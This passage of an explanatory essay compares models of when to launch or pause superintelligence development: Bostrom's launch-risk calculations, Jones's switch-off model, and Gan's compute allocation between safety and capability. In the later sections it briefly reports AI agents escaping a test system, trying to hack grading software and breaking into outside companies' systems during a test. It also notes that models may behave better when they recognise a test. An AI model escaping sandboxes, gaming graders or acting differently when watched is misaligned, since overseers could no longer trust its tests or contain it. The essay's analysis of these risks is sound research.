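The third feature is diminishing returns. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, though the average number of years is the same as if they refused. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a standard formula from economics in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. He bases how quickly the returns diminish on research on health choices. Before any discounting, this makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years.

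The table adds these features one at a time, for a starting risk of 50 percent. The waits are Bostrom's, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| What counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
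| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Adding diminishing returns | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These features hardly matter when safety progress is fast, and all four waits fall between three and four years. They matter much more when progress is slow, since an impatient person and a patient one can agree that the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, yet differ by 29 years about when to launch.

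With all three features and a 10 percent annual fall in risk, the best launch date is 8.4 years away, when the chance that the launch kills everyone is still 20.6 percent.

### If future generations count too

On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may come to exist, the deaths of individuals during the wait matter much less than whether humanity has a future. In the simplest version, the only downside of waiting is the background risk of extinction, so Binder's formula applies again. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and k = 0.2, the threshold is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5 percent. A launch risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 23 years to fall that far.

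| Yearly fall in launch risk | Counting only people alive today | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% (k = 0.02) | launch now, at 50% risk | wait 118 years, launch at 4.8% |
| About 18% (k = 0.2) | wait 7.7 years, launch at 10.8% | wait 23 years, launch at 0.5% |
| About 86% (k = 2) | wait 1.9 years, launch at 1.2% | wait 3.5 years, launch at 0.05% |

How long it would be worth waiting depends on whose interests count. The two views on this differ by less than two years if safety research is very productive, but by more than a century if it is slow. The disagreement may therefore matter little in practice, but only if research is quick.

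Launching today can also be a mistake on both views. With k = 0.2, people now alive can expect about 800 years of life if the launch comes after 23 years. That is less than the 1,040 years they could expect from the launch date that is best for them, but more than the 700 they could expect from launching now.

If the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, a one-point cut in launch risk is worth about ten years of delay, because waiting that long lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Bostrom's 2003 paper judged a one-point cut in existential risk to be worth more than ten million years of delay, because galaxies last for billions of years and one percent of a billion years is ten million. That figure holds only if the delay itself is harmless, so it doesn't by itself support waiting much longer than 23 years. The 2003 argument still explains why the impersonal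 wait is so much longer than the person-affecting one, since someone who counts future generations can almost ignore the lost years and needs to consider only the risks.

In the same paper, Bostrom described the trade-off he would calculate more than twenty years later. He wrote that for someone who counts only existing people, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe.

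### When to switch a risky AI off

In these models the danger comes on a single day, but *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies an AI whose danger builds up with use, and asks how long society should keep it running. In the main example, each year the AI runs brings 10 percent economic growth and a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones, an economist, calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

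Society should stop when a year of life becomes too valuable to risk for more growth. Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or roughly six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should stop when the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that is a multiple of 10.

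How soon the multiple rises from six to ten depends on how quickly the happiness from extra money shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness (economists call this log utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years of running the AI, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If happiness instead levels off towards a maximum, as it does in many economic models, consumption only has to grow by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1, the AI should be stopped once the multiple reaches 10/2 = 5. Americans are already at six, so they should never switch it on.

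A second model treats the danger as a one-off and calculates how much of it would be worth accepting. When happiness levels off in the same way, society should accept at most a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Even an AI that delivered infinite wealth immediately would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. But if faster growth came with a fall in the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer life is valuable in the same way that avoiding extinction is, while wealth soon stops making people much happier. This helps explain why Bostrom, who starts from life extension, arrives at such high acceptable risks.

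In this second model, caring more about the distant future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also brings longer lives, a planner who barely discounts the future would accept a risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones compares using the AI at once with never using it, which is why this result looks like the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion in 2003. A planner who could wait for a safer version would have good reason to wait, and Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be the best policy.

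### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

Bostrom's 2026 paper drew strong criticism, and he answered some of it in the online discussion that followed.

Many critics objected that existing people care about more than their own survival. They also want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom's paper does consider love of family. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this still leaves out concern for future generations.

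In the discussion, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, though he does not think it is the whole truth. He thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on present comforts than on preventing climate change.

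Even a little concern for the future changes the answer a great deal. Suppose existing people would give up a tenth of their expected life for the sake of later generations. In the example with k = 0.2, they could then wait about 16 years instead of 7.7, and the chance that the launch kills everyone would drop from 10.8 percent to about 2 percent. In the last few years before the person-affecting date, launching and waiting are almost equally good for existing people, so they can make their descendants much safer by giving up a modest amount of their own expected life.

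Critics also attacked the figure of 97 percent. Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that such a risk was acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of his simplest model. His own later assumptions support this answer, since they reduce the limit to 61 percent. Häggström finds this kind of answer too convenient, and accuses Bostrom of making striking claims in favour of a fast launch while leaving himself room to say that they follow only from one narrow premise. The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition without adding that the comparison depends on whose interests count.

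A deeper problem is that the calculation treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom accepts this reading in a footnote. Almost anyone would refuse a lottery that killed a random 97 percent of humanity so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Yet the lottery would leave survivors who could have children and carry on what people value, while the gamble on AI would most likely leave nobody. Bostrom replied that killing a random group may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would produce very unequal results. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they do not make total extinction any less bad. Jones makes the same simplification in his models, but concedes that many people would not treat the two cases as equivalent and might therefore accept less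 risk.

Bostrom's choice of 1,400 years for the long life matters less than it seems, although some critics thought he had rigged the result with it. If that life lasted a million years instead, the 7.7-year wait would shrink by less than two months. Only a much shorter life would change the wait substantially. For example, a life expectancy of 60 years would lengthen it to 13 years.

More seriously, the model omits outcomes worse than death. A badly aligned system might cause them, as might people who used an obedient one to rule everyone else. If such a failure were as bad as success is good, the risk threshold would halve and the wait in the same example would grow by about three and a half years.

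Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. He estimates that if people became confident that doctors would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would cause about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AI takes several decades, but he pointed out in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He does not estimate the breakthrough's probability, and he assumes in his main results that it won't happen.

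The models also assume that one planner chooses the launch date for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the timing of AI and that attempts to delay it could make the timing worse. Even if someone did control it, people would want different dates. A person with eight years left to live, facing a 50 percent initial risk with k = 0.2, should wait only about 16 months. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting until the risk is tiny or old age approaches. Bostrom argues that a planner who gave extra weight to the worst-off would launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. That argument assumes the planner has the authority to make this choice, and launching earlier would expose the young to a large risk for other people's benefit.

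### Which inputs decide the answer

The rate of safety progress, k, often matters more than the starting risk, although the starting risk gets the most attention in public debate. With k = 0.2, two people who put the starting risk at 50 and 80 percent would choose launch dates less than two and a half years apart. With k = 0.02, the first would launch today and the second would wait almost twenty years.

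Safety progress also affects how much the moral question matters, since the gap between the two views grows from less than two years to more than a century as research slows down. Yet k is the input that the models explain least. They assume that the risk falls simply because time passes, at a constant percentage rate, whether or not anyone uses the time well. (In his more elaborate models, Bostrom lets the rate change as development proceeds and lets tests reveal how dangerous a system is.)

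Not knowing k is a reason to wait a little when the starting risk is high. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and nobody knows whether k is 0.02 or 0.2. In the basic model, a year's delay shortens the average person's expected life by about three years if progress is slow, and lengthens it by about 107 years if progress is faster. The delay is therefore worth it if there is even a 3 percent chance of the faster rate. At a starting risk of 5 percent, a year's delay shortens expected life at either rate, so someone who counts only existing people would have no reason to wait to find out which rate is right.

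## How much safety does an extra month buy?

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, the launch risk falls at a steady rate whatever people do with the time. In Gan's model, it falls only when researchers learn something, and learning takes compute that the developer could have used to serve customers or build stronger models.

### Why waiting can make things worse

Suppose safety research achieves nothing at all. The cumulative hazard of the takeoff period is then

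H = (state hazard per month × months of exposure) + (step hazard per unit of capability × capability gained)

Slowing down increases only the first term, the hazard from the models in use. If that hazard is 1 percent a month and the steps add 0.2 in total, an 18-month takeoff has a total hazard of H = 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, or a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. Stretching the same progress over 30 months raises H to 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 percent.

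Gan gets the same result in a fuller simulation, which starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk. One proposed rule reserves most compute for customers and safety research. It cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to about 8 percent, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe to about 80 percent. Another rule makes developers do capability research with models that are 21 months old. That raises the probability to about 92 percent, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

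The one exception is a year's pause at the very start, which lowers the probability to about 70 percent even if nobody learns anything. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer afterwards passes through the dangerous later levels faster than it otherwise would. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that a step is equally dangerous however quickly a developer takes it. People who worry about an overhang fear that faster steps are more dangerous, in which case the same pause could increase the risk.

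Compute freed by a restriction doesn't automatically go to safety either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week. Chips allocated to other models rose by enough to offset about 85 percent of that drop, as researchers found other experiments to run.

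### How research lowers the hazard

Gan's developer has a stock of compute, K, that doubles every six months. It divides this among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares x, s and i:

x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

The pace grows with the square root of the compute for capability research, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) represents recursive self-improvement and grows tenfold from start to end, because stronger models do research faster.

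Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × σ × y(s)

Here σ is the safety yield, the knowledge that a month of work adds when safety research has its usual 5 percent of compute. Nobody knows the true yield, so Gan multiplies the estimate by a productivity factor, a. If research turns out half as productive as the estimate, a is 0.5. The last factor shows how much extra compute helps:

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)

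Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn by watching how released models behave. The other half depends on compute for safety research, which has diminishing returns. Doubling safety research's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and giving it all the compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Knowledge then scales down the hazard:

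λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The terms in brackets are the state hazard of the current AI system and the step hazard of moving to a stronger one. Each time S rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the hazard halves. Knowledge also lasts in the basic model, so a method that researchers learn on today's AI system protects people from every later one.

With Gan's estimate of the yield, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is

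(yield × hazard still to come) − (hazard of standing still)

At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The month of delay therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent, ignoring any growth in compute during the pause.

### A ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise both that AI will never be too dangerous and that a rival will not catch up. Gan turns these promises into two limits. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. Under the deadline, each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months late. Takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, so the developer has 30 months to complete it.

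Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means catastrophe would come after 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. At the usual 5 percent share, each halving takes eight months and reaching the ceiling takes almost four years.

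The general formula for the shortest possible time is

T = ln(h(1)/c) / (a × σ × y(1))

where h(1) is the final model's unprotected state hazard, c is the ceiling and y(1) is the multiplier when all compute goes to safety. The time is inversely proportional to productivity, so the job fits into 30 months only if a is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. If safety research is less productive than that, no schedule can keep both promises, since reordering the work doesn't make anyone learn faster. The table applies Gan's formula to several levels of productivity.

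| Productivity compared with the estimate | Shortest time to meet the ceiling | Lowest monthly risk from the final model after 30 months of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 0.2% |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 5% |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 8% |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 38% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a developer that spent all its compute on safety for 30 months would have none left to build the final model. Gan's workable plan, which begins with a year of nothing but safety research, needs a productivity of at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't show whether any plan would succeed.

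At a productivity of exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75 percent chance, but that figure assumes the full estimated productivity. At 0.69, full speed would be even more dangerous, so comparing the two figures understates how much the plan reduces the risk. The plan would be hard on customers, who would get no service for 30 months.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than the 8 percent figure suggests. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plan does better because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. Gan points out that limiting the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

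### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

Hardly any of the numbers behind these estimates are measured. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk, the number of companies and the year a rival would need to catch up are all judgements by the AI Futures Project. The compute shares, the diminishing returns and the tenfold speed-up of research are Gan's assumptions. The growth of compute is closest to a measurement. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

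The safety yield is also based on judgements. The AI Futures Project thinks the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause at the start, although the project lists a pause as a separate option. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, so a year of research would have to remove about 63 percent of it, or roughly 8 percent of what remains each month.

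The yield is therefore a forecast about a policy, converted into a monthly rate. A modest change in that forecast would change the conclusion. If the group had expected the policy to leave a 55 percent risk instead of 40, the same method would give a yield about 0.56 times as large. With the models' dangers held fixed, that is just below the 0.57 needed to keep both promises. Few forecasters could justify choosing 40 percent over 55 for a policy nobody has tried.

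Gan also reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, which readers may find more plausible than 75 percent, and gets the same productivity requirements. They stay the same only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed where it is and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the lowest workable productivity would be about 0.35 instead of 0.57, but nobody can check whether even that lower requirement is met.

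Gan also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its value. But a technique for inspecting a model might stop working on a successor that reasons differently. If half of what researchers learn loses its value over the takeoff period, a plan that begins with a year of safety research works only if research is more productive than Gan estimates. So how well safety methods carry over to stronger models may matter as much as how quickly people invent them.

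### How fast capability and safety research are moving

AI capabilities have been improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two years before. Anthropic says the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is about three doublings a year, up from fewer than two. A year of safety research therefore has to cover more new capabilities than it used to.

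AI systems are doing more of the research. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every working day of human labour. Between January and July, the agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

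Models have also become better at choosing the next step in a research project. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's step. The suggestions from Anthropic's best model were judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. When the researcher's next step was already a good one, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 percent of the time.

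It's less clear how much all this speeds up AI progress overall. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent thought AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

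Even an accurate survey of staff productivity would not show how much AI progress speeds up, because experiments also need chips. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disagrees, and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace.

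The best measured example of AI doing safety research is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The research problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

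That experiment supports the hope that safety research can speed up along with capability research. OpenAI gives the same hope as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated researcher could also work on alignment. But the agents did well on a problem that came with a score. Capability research has many such problems, such as making a program run faster. In alignment, researchers often don't know how to score success, particularly when a model might be hiding its intentions. Automation may therefore help capability research more, at least until people find better ways to measure safety.

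### Are the models themselves getting safer?

It's hard to tell how much an extra month improves safety, because developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one version of a model breaks out of a closed-off test system in 40 percent of trials and the next does so in 2.5 percent, which is four halvings. If every kind of danger fell that much between versions, Gan's 5.8 halvings would look easy to achieve.

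But developers can train against a fault they know about, while the chance of catastrophe might depend on faults that nobody has tested for. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The result would be good evidence that developers can fix a specific problem fast, but much weaker evidence about the yield in Gan's equations.

Some kinds of training may also make the problem harder. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test system in July 2026 were trying to raise their score, and they tried to hack the grading software.

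Developers want a model to help people, and the grader used in training is only an imperfect check on whether it does. A model that aims to score well with the grader will look better as training continues, even in cases where it is cheating. If stronger models are also better at cheating, safety researchers have more work to do on each new one. Gan's model allows for this, because the hazard before any protection rises with capability.

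OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will improve as fast as capability, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors shows that AI can make fast progress on a safety problem when that progress can be scored, but nobody has shown how much such progress reduces the chance of losing control of AI.

### What nobody can hurry

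The parts of a project that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose human review and watching what happens take up a quarter of the time in a safety project, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of its former time, so it goes about three times as fast. If only a tenth of a capability project stays slow, the same AI makes it more than five times as fast. These shares are made up, but they show how safety could fall behind even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work.

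At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has already become a bottleneck. Part of the review can be automated. Anthropic found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A developer could remove these delays by asking people to check less, but it would give up the protection that the checks provide.

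Long observation is harder to speed up. Suppose a company wanted to show, from its record alone, that a model's hazard was below 1 percent a month. If the hazard were actually 1 percent, the chance of getting through n months without a catastrophe would be e^(−0.01n), which falls to 5 percent when n is about 300. The company would therefore need about 25 years without a catastrophe to be reasonably confident. Running many copies of the model reveals common faults much sooner, but it reveals less about dangers that emerge slowly or depend on how the whole world reacts. This is one reason a ceiling on monthly hazard has to rely on assessors' judgement.

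Public decisions take calendar time too. Anthropic observes that more intelligence doesn't make it possible to hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates, or to learn early what a drug does over decades of use. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on informed democratic choices. Legislators have to hear evidence, and a new regulator has to hire people and make some mistakes before it knows its job. Faster AI can help them draft and analyse documents, but it can't much shorten the time people take to argue and build trust.

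For this kind of preparation, slowing AI development has a clear advantage over spending more on research. With next year's tools, a technical team might do in one month what takes it three months now, but a parliament probably won't speed up that much. If society mainly needs time to observe and decide, another month is valuable even when it produces no technical result. But somebody has to be observing or deciding during that month, or it only adds exposure to risk.

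### Who should give up the compute?

Companies disclose little about how much they spend on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week of 2026. Anthropic's accounts imply that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If almost all the rest went to research, safety took about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's scenario.

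In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Under Gan's formula, raising safety's share of all compute from 5 percent to a third would make researchers learn about 80 percent faster. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the nearly sevenfold increase in compute.

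The developer can take the extra compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps capability on schedule but makes the service worse. If it comes from capability research, everyone waits longer for better models. Knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level of capability, but people are also exposed to each model for longer. In Gan's baseline, taking a unit of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers.

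But slowing research also hurts customers more than taking compute from them directly, provided the developer can give them the research chips once the takeoff period ends. Finishing late then delays a big improvement in service, which makes customers' total loss about 68 percent larger. For a modest safety programme, it is therefore better to take the compute from customers. If the research chips could never serve customers, finishing late would matter less, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

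Gan's main example limits the customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If safety gets a constant share of compute, that limit allows a share of 14.8 percent, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Giving safety more of its compute early reduces the probability further for the same loss. In the best plan Gan tested that leaves capability research alone, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range, which lowers the probability to 51 percent.

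Early safety work does better because its lessons protect people for longest. Customers also lose less, because there is less compute at that stage and the models are weaker. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Gan assumes that methods learned early still work on later models. These gains would shrink if the methods went out of date.

A more ambitious safety programme should take compute from capability research as well as from customers. Each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left, and once they have lost about 30 percent of their service, slowing research does less harm. Capability research should also contribute when it already takes a very large share of compute, which in Gan's baseline means more than 64 percent. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to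 something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that Anthropic should fund extra safety by slowing capability research. The conclusion is tentative because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64 percent.

The answer also depends on whether improving safety mainly takes chips or time. If nine tenths of the usual learning needed no dedicated compute, slowing capability research would be the better choice whatever happened to the chips later. The share would be that high if developers learned mostly by watching how people use models and where the models fail. Gan has no measurement of this share and assumes it is half.

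### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety work also makes models more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it became a standard way of turning a raw language model into a product. Better tools for understanding a model might also help engineers improve it. Moving compute from capability to safety work could therefore delay capabilities less than a developer expected, because some of the safety work would also improve them.

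Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent directly on capability research. In the main example, where customers give up the compute, this barely changes the probability of catastrophe, which is 58.7 percent instead of 58.1. But better models arrive sooner, so customers lose less, and the developer could do more safety research for the same loss of service. A regulator who knew this in advance could lower the probability by about another five points.

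This result is reassuring about spillovers only within Gan's model, where the extra speed is small and safety knowledge protects against every later AI system. The reassurance would not extend to a discovery that improved capability a great deal and safety only a little. Such a discovery would also be hard to regulate, since safety and capability research use the same chips and often the same experiments. A company could label a project as safety research in good faith and still find a faster way to build its next model.

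## At what point in development is slowing down worth most?

A developer with some months to spare has to choose when to use them. Safety researchers learn more from later models, and what they learn has less time to go out of date. But a developer that waits to slow down faces the earlier dangers without that knowledge, and has a more dangerous model in use when it finally stops. Bostrom's 2026 paper favours a late pause, while in Gan's model an early one is usually better, mainly because the two assume the danger arises at different points.

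### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's multiphase model divides the wait for superintelligence into two phases. In Phase 1, the system does not exist yet, so safety researchers study weaker models and develop theory, making moderate progress. Phase 2 begins once developers could deploy the system and lasts until they do. Researchers can now examine it, run it under restrictions and use its help. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about a year after that. Then the easier problems run out, and progress returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years before becoming very slow.

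His basic model shows why this pattern favours a short pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launch risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and that research then reduces it at a rate of k = 2 for six months before k drops to 0.2. During those six months, the developer should wait unless the risk falls to 1.2 percent. At the end of them, the risk is still 7.4 percent. But with k at 0.2, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 10.8 percent, so the developer should launch then.

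Those six months achieve as much as five years of Phase 1 work at k = 0.2. An extra year of Phase 1 would lower the final risk only from 7.4 to 6.0 percent, while 2.5 percent of people would die waiting, so it is better to hurry through Phase 1. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the capability would normally arrive after five years, but he finds a case in which the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

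The advice to hurry is weaker than the advice to pause because it relies on Bostrom's inflated death rate. At the more realistic 0.8 percent a year, the extra year of Phase 1 in this example would add more to people's expected lifespan than it took away. Someone who counts future generations would want that year even more.

Bostrom also lets the developer test the system during the pause. The developer runs a test each time research removes another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so a single pass does little to distinguish them, but repeated failures do reveal a very dangerous system. The best plan is therefore to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of fixing a date in advance. This usually leads to a launch within a year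 or two if the system was not very risky to begin with.

All this assumes that the pause happens. Bostrom treats its length as a choice for company leaders or policymakers, though he notes that the front-runner's lead is currently a few months at most. A developer that rushes through Phase 1 and then finds it can't pause has only made the danger arrive sooner.

The model also treats the system as harmless until its launch. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous as such systems approach, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But he assigns none of the launch risk to training or testing. A system can do harm before it reaches customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems during a test.

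No one has measured the burst either. Researchers plausibly learn faster when they can study the real system, but they might also find new problems faster than they can fix them.

### Most of the danger comes in three months

In Gan's scenario, every model in use and every step to a stronger one carries some risk of catastrophe. At full speed, the developer takes about 15 of the 18 months to cover the lower half of the capability range and only 3 to cover the upper half, because both compute and the models' help with research keep growing. Gan assumes that the upper half accounts for three quarters of the cumulative hazard, so that share falls within the last 3 months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A month at that final rate would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

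Those 3 months are not the best time to slow down, because by then there is less danger left for new knowledge to reduce, and standing still has become dangerous. A pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual share of compute, at month 16.7 if safety research gets the compute freed by the pause, and at month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

A 12-month pause at the very start of development, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By Gan's equations, the same pause in month 15 would lower it only to about 51 percent. Even if the later pause removed all the remaining danger, the probability would still be 29 percent, because the developer would already have gone through a quarter of the cumulative hazard.

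Gan gives an exact condition for choosing between an early pause that starts at t1 and a late one of the same length that starts at t2. The late pause is better if and only if

∫[t2 to T] λ × (e^(−z1) − e^(−z2)) du > ∫[t1 to t2] λ × (1 − e^(−z1)) du + E2 − E1

Here λ is the hazard at each moment u of the original path, which ends at T. z1 is the knowledge from the early pause that is still useful at that moment, and z2 is the same for the late pause. E1 and E2 are the hazards of standing still during each pause. The left side is the extra protection that the late pause gives after t2. The right side is the protection that the early pause would have given between the two dates, plus the extra danger of stopping with a stronger model.

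Bostrom's preference for a late pause follows from the same condition. If nothing dangerous happens before launch, the right side of the condition is zero, so a late pause is better whenever people learn more from it than from an early one.

Waiting becomes more attractive in Gan's scenario if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early knowledge fades. Knowledge in the scenario reduces hazard on a logarithmic scale, so if half of it is lost, methods that cut one AI model's hazard to a hundredth would cut a much later model's hazard only to a tenth. The table shows Gan's results for the 12-month pause.

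| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes apply, and even then it lowers the risk by 3 points. Fading knowledge raises the risk by about 15 points, so how long safety methods last matters much more than the exact date of the pause.

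A ceiling on monthly hazard can force a later start than the one that minimises total risk. Suppose both changes apply and the ceiling is 0.15 a month, about three times the ceiling in Gan's main scenario. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard under it. Knowledge from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect people from the last models, and a later pause would begin after the hazard had passed the ceiling. The best start date within that window leaves a 32 percent total risk of catastrophe, compared with 27 percent for the date that minimises total risk.

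### Starting a year late on the same schedule

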